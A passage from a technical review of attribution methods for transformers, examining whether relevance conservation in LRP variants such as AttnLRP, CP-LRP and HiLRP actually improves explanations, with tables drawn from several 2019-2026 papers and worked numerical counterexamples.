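*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to single feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this time with frozen attention weights. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct singular or plural verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The method beat Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten.

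Arora and colleagues prove that their rules, including the equal split for gated blocks, conserve relevance, but they report no measured sums. The proof leaves out biases, which is reasonable for Llama models.

Arora and colleagues also report that their method performed best on a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. This seems to conflict with the *Matryoshka attribution* results, in which a version with frozen attention weights scored less than half as high as Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues use a benchmark score that is higher for circuits that closely match the full model's behaviour at every size, and they report only the best variant of their method. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the setup.

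In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the LRP method and Integrated Gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 on both lists. The circuit was drawn from candidates selected by their LRP scores, which weakens this evidence.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic use the same freezing in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to diagram how a language model reaches an output. They first trained a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks that imitates the blocks' outputs using features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to concepts that people can recognise.

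For each prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as a constant. The substitute model's output now matches the original exactly. The resulting graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. An edge from feature s to node t has the weight

Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ,

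where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's value, before its activation function, with respect to aₛ. The backward pass stops at the feed-forward blocks, so each edge measures a direct effect that doesn't pass through other features.

The edges into a node in the graph sum to that node's value before its activation function. The graph therefore explains every active feature as well as the logit, each with its own total. LRP instead divides up a node's relevance, which is its share of the final output.

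Biases and reconstruction errors need separate treatment. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) show how to do this for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. They combine biases and other constants into a single number for each target feature and leave it out of the graph, while reconstruction errors get their own nodes. If a feature's value is 3.0 and its constants account for 0.4, its incoming edges must sum to 2.6, for example 2.5 from other features, 0.4 from the input and −0.3 from reconstruction errors.

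Mazur and colleagues keep the transcoder's own biases separate from its reconstruction error, so that the error nodes show only what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Counting the biases as part of the error would be mathematically equivalent.

The sums in both kinds of graph are exact by construction, up to rounding, until someone removes nodes or edges. Mazur and colleagues found that their standard pruning, which removed more than half of the nodes and about nine tenths of the edges, increased the average relative error in the equation by about 4 percentage points. Adding up a feature's edges from all positions in the image doesn't change the total, but it can hide positive and negative effects that cancel.

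To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1, and trace all paths back from the logits. This rule is also conserving, but it ignores signs. All the influence ends at either a token or a reconstruction error. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence stops there, much like relevance that a bias absorbs.

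Exact sums don't guarantee that the transcoder works the same way as the blocks it replaces. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the graph and measured the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the influence in the graph agreed fairly well with the measured effect, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

The graphs also don't show why the model attends where it does. In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention weights through pairs of features and add these explanations to the graphs.

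Later work has kept the basic design. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) detaches the same two quantities and gives reconstruction errors their own nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that read images and text, and derives the sum rule from the fact that the frozen model is linear.

### Steering a model as it writes

Models that take images or sound as well as text sometimes describe things that aren't there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to compare the relevance of the image or audio tokens with that of the text. Text received most of the relevance, and the imbalance tended to be greatest when the model was wrong.

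The method tries to correct this before the model produces each token. It adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers so that the image or audio tokens receive more relevance, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It discards these adjustments after each token and never changes the model's weights.

On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, the method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on one set of images, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. In a captioning test, the share of captions mentioning a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. But the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present (72% instead of 75.2%), so some of the improvement may come from less detailed captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on both measures.

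The work assumes conservation when it treats relevance scores as additive contributions, although AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. But the steering doesn't depend on the total relevance, because its objective passes the scores through a softmax. Adding the same amount to every token's relevance would change the total but not the objective.

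## Is conservation itself what makes the explanations better?

Conservation is probably only part of the reason the explanations are better. Conserving rules usually outperform Gradient × Input, but they also divide the relevance differently among the inputs, in addition to making the scores add up. A correct total cannot improve a ranking of the inputs, although conservation inside the network can, because it affects the balance between different routes through the model. The choice of rule often matters more.

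### The case for a causal effect

Mehri and colleagues make the strongest claim, that unbalanced gradients are the root cause of poor gradient explanations in transformers. They argue that gradients worked well on older image networks because their layers kept the balance. In their view, ordinary gradients give too much weight to components that react strongly to small changes and send misleading negative signals through the denominators in LayerNorm.

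Failing to conserve relevance can change how tokens rank only when there is more than one route from input to output. Suppose token A gets its relevance through a skip connection and token B through the block beside it, and their correct shares are 3 and 2. If the block doubles relevance, B gets 4 and overtakes A. The error compounds over successive blocks. If five blocks in a row each double relevance, relevance that passes through all five is multiplied by 2⁵ = 32, while relevance that skips them is unchanged. Local conservation prevents this by requiring each block to pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives.

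Some of the evidence fits this account well. When Mehri and colleagues restored the ordinary doubling in the gated blocks of the image transformer EVA2-S and kept all their other corrections, the deletion score fell from 74.1 to 69.8. Across seven image transformers, the corrected gradients raised the average score of Gradient × Input from 30.7 to 45.1 and that of attention × gradient from 48.7 to 51.5. The scores that attention × gradient assigns don't add up to the output with or without the correction, so its improvement must come from better gradients inside the network.

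Other results give less support to the idea that conservation alone determines an explanation's quality. If it did, each further violation should make the explanation worse, but in the deletion test on EVA2-S, restoring the ordinary gradient in LayerNorm alone did more damage than restoring it in both LayerNorm and attention. In a second test on the same model, which compares the heatmap with the outline of the pictured object, the score did fall with each further violation. It was 79.4 with every correction, about 72 with the ordinary gradient restored in only attention or only LayerNorm, and 66.2 with it restored in both.

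The corrections can also make explanations worse. On a set of X-ray images, they lowered the deletion score of Gradient × Input from 25.5 to 21.6. CP-LRP (19.2) and AttnLRP (22.8) also did worse than plain Gradient × Input there.

### Why a correct total cannot improve a ranking

Suppose an explanation gives three tokens scores of 6, 3 and 1, but the logit is 2. Multiplying every score by 0.2 gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 2. This doesn't change the order of the tokens or the result of any removal test.

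Multiplying the scores by f/S keeps their order whenever their sum S has the same sign as the output f, because f/S is then positive. If S is zero or has the opposite sign, adding (f − S)/n to each of the n scores makes them sum to f and also keeps their order. Any method can therefore have a perfect conservation ratio without ranking the inputs any better.

The argument applies to most of the tests described so far, including the removal tests and the checks of which token comes first. Multiplying by a positive constant also leaves signs, shares and correlations unchanged, so it cannot affect the share of positive relevance on a verb's subject or the agreement with activation patching. But adding a constant can change signs and the order of the absolute values, which Ali and colleagues used in their pruning test.

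Totals can matter when a ranking combines scores from several inputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, for example, masked genes in an order taken from separate sets of cells. If such an order comes from averaging scores over many cells, a cell with inflated scores gets too much weight, and correct totals could help.

LRP researchers don't accept rescaling as a substitute for real conservation. Arras and colleagues left out the methods of Voita and Chefer partly because those methods enforce conservation "artificially" through a normalisation step. That objection makes sense only if what matters is how relevance moves inside the network. The total can be correct even when there are errors inside the network, as in the earlier example of two attention heads whose errors cancelled.

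FullGrad+, the best method in the image tests of Mehri and colleagues, does not conserve the total. It adds the Gradient × Input maps of every layer and the bias scores. With corrected gradients, each layer's map sums to roughly the whole output, so the combined scores sum to about the output multiplied by the number of layers. FullGrad+ averaged 64.2 in the deletion test, compared with 45.1 for the corrected map at the input alone. Dividing its scores by the number of layers would nearly restore the total without changing its deletion result.

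### Rules that conserve equally but explain differently

If conservation were enough, rules that conserve relevance equally well should give equally good explanations. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares four such rules on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that multiply their signals by gates. The rules differ in how they divide a product's relevance between the signal and the gate.

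Two of the tests used tiny networks that had to find two numbers in a sequence and add or subtract them, so all the relevance should go to those two numbers. The third test removed up to three words from a film review in order of relevance and measured the loss of accuracy. Its scale runs from 0, the result of removing random words, to 100, the result of choosing the words by deleting each one and measuring the effect.

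| Rule for products | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes everything | 99.95% | 99.3% | 97 |
| In proportion to the two values | 18.1% | 15.0% | 15 |
| In proportion to their absolute values | 18.0% | 15.1% | −1 |
| Equal split | 54.1% | 42.3% | −3 |
| Gradient × Input, for comparison | 99.7% | 98.3% | 66 |

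All four rules conserve relevance at the product, but only one of them works. Gradient × Input has no conserving rule for products and still beats the other three in every column. The comparison is imperfect because a rule that sends relevance to the gates can lose some of it to their bias terms, so the rules may differ somewhat in how much relevance reaches the inputs.

The equal split does worst on the film reviews, but AttnLRP uses it for attention products, and it worked best for the gates in Mamba. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that even among LSTMs, some modified versions benefit from a different rule than the standard ones do. The right way to divide a product evidently depends on what its factors do in the network, which conservation does not take into account.

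Similarly, replacing the ε-rule with the γ-rule more than doubled CP-LRP's score on the image model ViT-B-16, although the ε-rule already conserved relevance almost exactly, apart from biases.

### Explanations that lose relevance

AttnLRP's softmax step does not conserve relevance, yet AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 and worse on GPT-2. Mehri and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They measured both the error in the sum and the quality of the explanation on the same seven image transformers, and the table gives the averages.

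| Method | Error in the sum | Deletion score | Match with the object's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.3 | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| DecompX | 199.1 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| CP-LRP | 216.1 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

The two methods with the smallest errors give the worst explanations. A small error doesn't prove that a method conserves relevance, so this result doesn't mean that conservation makes explanations worse.

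The comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is more useful. AttnLRP has the smaller error on all seven models and the better deletion score on five of them, which gives some support to the claim that conservation improves explanations. But on DeiT3-H, CP-LRP had the better score, 56.3 against 40.7, with an error three times as large. The two methods also use different rules for attention and gated blocks, which could explain AttnLRP's better scores on the other five models.

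Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, came closer to changing only the softmax step. They applied LRP to ViT-B-16 with settings similar to AttnLRP's, but sent relevance only through the values, skipping the softmax. Their version and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a removal test on 1,000 images, so avoiding the step that loses relevance made no difference to the score. Integrated Gradients, which conserves relevance in theory, scored 0.10, close to the −0.02 for random relevance scores.

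### Giving relevance to positions

Attention does not account for token order unless the model adds position information. The image transformer DeiT adds a learned position vector Pᵢ to each patch's embedding Eᵢ, so its first layer receives zᵢ = Eᵢ + Pᵢ. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

*Revisiting LRP*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Bakish, Zimerman, Chefer and Wolf, blames earlier LRP methods for ignoring this information. Its first lemma concerns models like DeiT. Conservation requires that

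Σ R(zᵢ) = Σ R(Eᵢ) + Σ R(Pᵢ),

so a method that keeps only the first sum on the right loses whatever belongs to the positions. In the DeiT models, positions accounted for between 9% and 22% of the relevance.

The lemma is correct, but it affects only methods that separate the two vectors and then discard one. Ali and colleagues summed the relevance of the combined vectors, so they lost no relevance this way. In Llama, the rotation is a fixed linear operation on each query and key, and the usual rules already conserve relevance there.

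For DeiT, the new rule divides each entry's relevance in proportion to the two parts:

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Eᵢ + Pᵢ + ε) · R(zᵢ).

If the patch contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1, and the entry's relevance is 2, the position receives 0.5. For rotary encoding, *Revisiting LRP* treats the rotation as one factor of a product and applies AttnLRP's equal split. Half the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the position, and the other half continues toward the tokens. Every layer has its own rotation, so the method keeps a separate positional score for each layer and adds these scores at the end.

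The paper also gives a rule for ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts the matching scores according to the distance i − j between two tokens. As printed, the rule gives the two positions shares of i/(i − j) and j/(i − j). For positions 10 and 9, the shares are 10 and 9, which sum to 19 instead of 1, so the second share should be negative.

Another lemma describes a small model whose output depends only on position, while existing rules give every token a score of zero. But the example leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would sum to 1, and since every token has the same value, the output would no longer depend on position.

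The experiments don't test an explanation that conserves relevance. The method's final step discards all negative scores before summing over entries and layers, so a token whose entries have relevances of 3 and −2 receives 3 instead of 1. The resulting map generally doesn't sum to the output, even if every earlier step conserves relevance.

The table shows results on language models. Higher activation scores and smaller errors in the logits are better. "Positions only" uses the positional relevance and ignores the relevance of the tokens' content.

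| Model and task | Activation: AttnLRP | Activation: positions only | Activation: full method | Error: AttnLRP | Error: positions only | Error: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | .779 | .771 | .796 | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA 2-7B quantised, film reviews | .774 | .758 | .785 | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | .803 | .788 | .806 | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
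| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | .365 | .374 | .377 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | .559 | .557 | .562 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The full method beats AttnLRP in every row, though often by little. It reduces error on TinyLlama by 39%; the 51% that the paper attributes to it is the figure for positions only. The usual rules already conserve relevance in the rotation, so the gains cannot come from repairing a violation there.

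The improvements seem to depend on the step that breaks conservation, which collects positive scores from each layer separately. *Revisiting LRP* also tested a version without this step on LLaMA 2-7B. Its activation score was .759, below AttnLRP's .779, and it did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures reported for that model.

On DeiT, the method improved the results when the test removed the least relevant patches first, but the results were mixed when it removed the most relevant ones first:

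| DeiT model | Positions' share of relevance | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16.8% | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 52.9 → 55.9 |
| Small | 22.4% | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| Base | 9.2% | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 50.1 → 51.4 |

If the recovered relevance caused the gains, the Small model should have improved the most. But the Tiny model improved more in two of the tests and got worse in the third. Three models are too few to be sure, but positional relevance seems to help because of what it highlights, not how much of the total relevance it restores.

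### HiLRP and the zero-sum heatmaps

The first vision transformers kept one fixed grid of patches from start to finish. Hierarchical versions merge neighbouring patches as they go, and many of them restrict attention to small windows. AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Nishankar and colleagues designed HiLRP to cover them by sorting every operation into one of four types:

| Type | Examples | Rule |
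|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling | ε-rule or γ-rule |
| Bilinear mixing, a product of two quantities that both depend on the input | Attention weights times values | Freeze one factor |
| Normalisation or gating | LayerNorm, softmax | Freeze the denominator or the gate |
| Reindexing | Cutting the image into windows | Return relevance to where each value came from |

Each rule conserves relevance apart from biases and stabilisers, so any chain of these operations does too. Merging four patches, for example, joins their vectors end to end (reindexing) and multiplies the result by a matrix (a linear map). A new architecture therefore needs a new rule only if it contains a fifth type of operation. HiLRP also checks that every normalisation layer uses the frozen denominator and stops if one doesn't.

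Nishankar and colleagues compared the attention rules of CP-LRP and AttnLRP. CP-LRP's rule retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's retained 0.29. On ViT-B, AttnLRP's rule was better at locating the pictured object, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large. They chose CP-LRP's rule despite its weaker localisation because they wanted scores that decompose the logit.

They then ran HiLRP on the five hierarchical models where AttnLRP, which lacked some rules, had lost or inflated the total relevance. Localisation is the share of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object.

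| Model | AttnLRP: localisation | AttnLRP: conservation ratio | HiLRP: localisation | HiLRP: conservation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 98% | 3.08 | 96% | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 80% | 0.00 | 98% | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 84% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 93% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 89% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.16 |

HiLRP localises objects better than AttnLRP on all four models where AttnLRP's total relevance vanished, so repairing the rules probably helped. But AttnLRP still located the object in most images when its relevance scores summed to zero, and its inflated total on Swin-B did not visibly worsen the results.

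HiLRP's ratios are also far from 1. It loses 87% of the relevance before it reaches the pixels on EfficientViT-B1 and 23% on Swin-B, yet it localises the object equally often on both. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers. But the γ-rule's fractions add up to 1 for every γ, so biases in those layers may be a better explanation.

Their experiments with γ separate conservation from quality more directly. On Swin and PVT-v2, conservation held at every setting they tried, but localisation changed with γ.

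The localisation test is easy to pass. Most objects are large and near the centre, so a fixed bright spot in the middle of every image also does very well. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a second test. They divided each image into segments, estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orders, and measured how well each method's ranking of the segments agreed with these values. The table gives rank correlations over 50 images, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

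| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

HiLRP has the best agreement on all three models, but conservation doesn't explain the other results. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by their gradients and doesn't conserve relevance, nearly ties with HiLRP on Swin-T. Integrated Gradients does no better than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The comparison also leaves out AttnLRP, so it can't show whether restoring the lost relevance improved the agreement.

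Nishankar and colleagues propose using the conservation ratio to test whether an explanation is valid. This makes sense for anyone who wants to read the scores as shares of the logit. But a study that counts conservation as part of explanation quality cannot use that part of its result as evidence that conservation improves quality.

### Separating the two effects

A clean experiment would change only conservation. The simplest version would multiply the scores of a finished explanation by ½, 1 and 2, which keeps their order fixed, and check how well each set of scores predicts the size of the change in the logit when a token is removed. If the conserving set predicted best, that would mean conservation gives the scores a useful scale. The experiment could not show whether conservation improves the ranking, because all three sets rank the tokens the same way.

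Testing local conservation requires a change inside the network. After each block's normalisation, with its denominator frozen, one could add a line with an adjustable factor k:

```
y = k * y + (1 - k) * y.detach()
```

The model's output stays the same, but the backward pass now multiplies the relevance at this point by k. The step conserves relevance when k = 1, halves it when k = ½, and doubles it when k = 2. It still divides relevance among the vector's entries in the same proportions, so k changes only the balance between the block and the skip connection. In the example with tokens A and B, raising k from 1 to 2 would leave A's score at 3 and raise B's from 2 to 4.

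If local conservation causes the improvement, the results should be best near k = 1 on most models. The final normalisation is a useful control. Every route passes through it, so changing k there multiplies all the scores by the same number and should not change their ranking. A change in ranking would suggest a bug.

In gated blocks, one can directly compare the effect of conservation with that of the choice of rule. Let a and b be the factors by which the backward pass multiplies the gradients of the two branches. Mehri and colleagues prove that if each branch conserves relevance, their product does too whenever a + b = 1. One can therefore change how relevance is divided between the branches while conserving it, or keep a = b and change the total.

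The MambaLRP experiments on gates include three of the relevant settings, although they were designed to check whether each rule was useful. The equal split sets both factors to ½, and freezing the gate sets one to 1 and the other to 0. Both of these conserve relevance, while the ordinary gradient breaks conservation because it sets both factors to 1.

Replacing the ordinary gradient with the equal split restores conservation without changing the division between the branches, and it raises the scores by 0.26 on film reviews and 0.69 on images. Replacing the frozen gate with the equal split changes only the division, and it raises the scores by 0.40 on film reviews and 1.12 on images. In these two models, local conservation improved the explanations, but dividing the same total better improved them more.

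## Can scores add up and still mislead?

They can. The simplest case is a method that assigns the whole output to the first part of the input, as the earlier example did with the first pixel. For the review "a dull plot but superb acting", it would assign the full 2.0 to the word "a", which conserves relevance but doesn't explain the prediction.

The dummy axiom rules out this method, because "a" had no effect on the logit. But some rules that look sensible at every layer also violate that axiom, and others give different explanations for two models that always produce the same output.

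### Relevance for an input with no effect

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Its two hidden neurons compute n₁ = x₁ + 100x₂ and n₂ = 100x₂, and its output is n₁ − n₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is x₁.

| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

The z⁺-rule ignores n₂ because its contribution is negative, and gives all the relevance to n₁. n₁ then passes 100/101 of that relevance to x₂. The basic rule also passes relevance through n₂, so the two large scores of x₂ cancel, as its contributions do in the network.

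*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same technique on an image classifier. It inserts a linear layer before the final one, designed so that the added contributions cancel and the classifier's outputs stay the same. The z⁺-rule then moves nearly all the relevance to regions of the image that are not connected to the output. These networks are artificial, but a conservation check would not reveal the same fault in a trained network.

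### Implementation invariance

Inserting a layer that doesn't change what a network computes arguably shouldn't change the explanation either. This follows from implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues define as the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network is built. Training from different starting points may also produce different weights that compute the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without implementation invariance, scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

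Ordinary gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps are. LRP's basic rule also satisfies it on ReLU networks, where the rule equals Gradient × Input. Other LRP rules are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

Sundararajan and colleagues' counterexample uses two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

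The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. If x₁ is below 1, both output zero, and otherwise the order makes no difference. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1.

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, bias as an extra neuron | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| Basic rule, bias omitted from the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
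| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 |

In this example, forcing LRP to conserve relevance breaks implementation invariance. If the bias keeps its share, both networks get the same scores, but the scores sum to 2 instead of 1. Omitting the bias corrects the sum but makes the two networks' scores differ. Integrated Gradients satisfies both requirements.

### Multiplying three numbers

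*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the function y = x₁x₂x₃ to prove that AttnLRP's equal split for products violates the axiom of implementation invariance even without biases. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. If a network computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, AttnLRP gives 12 units of relevance to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it then divides into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network computes x₂x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each.

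| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Suppose the output is 24, the product of three inputs. The Shapley value divides a product equally among its factors, so each input gets 8. Leave-one-out scores each input by how much the output drops when that input is set to zero. Setting any one of them to zero makes the whole product zero, so each input gets 24 and the scores add up to three times the output.

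Both LRP explanations conserve relevance, but they disagree about whether x₁ or x₃ matters more. The function gives no reason to rank either one higher. Multiplying all three factors in a single operation would give each a relevance of 8, so the problem comes from splitting the relevance in half twice.

Attention contains a product of three matrices, the queries Q, keys K and values V. Without the softmax, a network can compute this product as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication gives half of it to the values in the first case and half to the queries in the second.

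To measure the effect, You and colleagues built two such networks with shared weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits, with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's pixel scores had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two networks, while Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for both. An attribution can evidently satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree with the effect of removing pixels, since Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

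The computation in an ordinary transformer can't be regrouped this way, because the model applies the softmax to the matching scores before averaging the values. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is flawed, but not how much the flaw affects the models people use.

### Leave-one-out scores on BERT

You et al. also compared LRP with leave-one-out on BERT models that classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and measured how well each method's scores correlated with these changes. They also ran the usual removal tests, where a higher score is better.

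| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, although AttnLRP has a slightly higher removal score. On IMDB, the two methods correlate almost equally with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP has the higher removal score.

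You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. However, switching to CP-LRP both stops relevance from passing through the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

They then used CP-LRP's attention rule in only some of BERT's twelve layers and kept AttnLRP's rule in the others:

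| Layers with CP-LRP's rule | SST: correlation | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| First six | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| Last six | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| Last two | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| All but the first | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All twelve (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

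On SST, most of the gain in correlation comes from the later layers, and changing only the last six works slightly better than changing all twelve. You et al. report the same pattern for IMDB, except that the first six layers help more there and changing the last two lowers the correlation.

The two measures also rank the versions differently. The version that correlates best with leave-one-out on SST has a lower removal score than plain AttnLRP, and changing the last two layers on IMDB improves the removal score but reduces the correlation. Some of these differences may be noise. The results have no margins of error, and on SST, once the rule has been changed in every other layer, changing it in the first layer too lowers the removal score from 0.98 to 0.79.

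### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

A defender of LRP can reply that leave-one-out doesn't conserve relevance either, so disagreement with it is weak evidence against LRP. For the product of three numbers, leave-one-out scores sum to 72 instead of 24. The method can also miss inputs that matter. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either word is enough for a positive verdict, removing one doesn't change the verdict, so both words score zero. The Shapley value would give each word half the credit.

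Matching leave-one-out is Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n with n = 1, and conservation relative to a baseline is Sensitivity-n with n equal to the number of inputs. No set of scores can satisfy both when the individual effects don't sum to the total effect.

But You et al. measure correlation, which ignores scale, so leave-one-out's wrong total doesn't explain LRP's low correlations. In the product example, the Shapley value and leave-one-out each give the three inputs equal scores, and both LRP explanations are wrong by either standard.

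The stronger objection is that leave-one-out itself does badly when the test removes many tokens. On IMDB, its removal score is less than half that of either LRP method. It measures each token's effect with all the others present, which is a poor guide to that effect when half the review's words are missing. Masking may also produce texts unlike those the model was trained on, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing a single word, but that doesn't make it the standard for dividing the logit among words.

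### An impossibility theorem

Someone might also use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed slightly. A bank customer, for example, may want to know whether a higher credit score would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods whose scores add up can fail completely at this task.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs. If f is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives each feature a score that depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

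The setting must also meet two conditions. Some baseline inputs must lie outside the small neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Now suppose the user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any decision based only on the scores of a complete and linear method,

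specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip does equally well. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near x and changes its slope elsewhere until the feature has any score one likes. Here is a case with one input, x = 1, and a baseline of 0:

| | Model A: f(x) = x | Model B: f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of raising x slightly | Output rises | Output falls |
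| Score from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |

The gradient separates the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can when the neighbourhood is small enough.

The guarantee is about the worst case, so a complete method could still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case, both at predicting the direction of a change and at finding features the model was sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which can take thousands of runs.

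The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that are both complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but plenty of methods are both complete and linear.

### Does the theorem apply to LRP?

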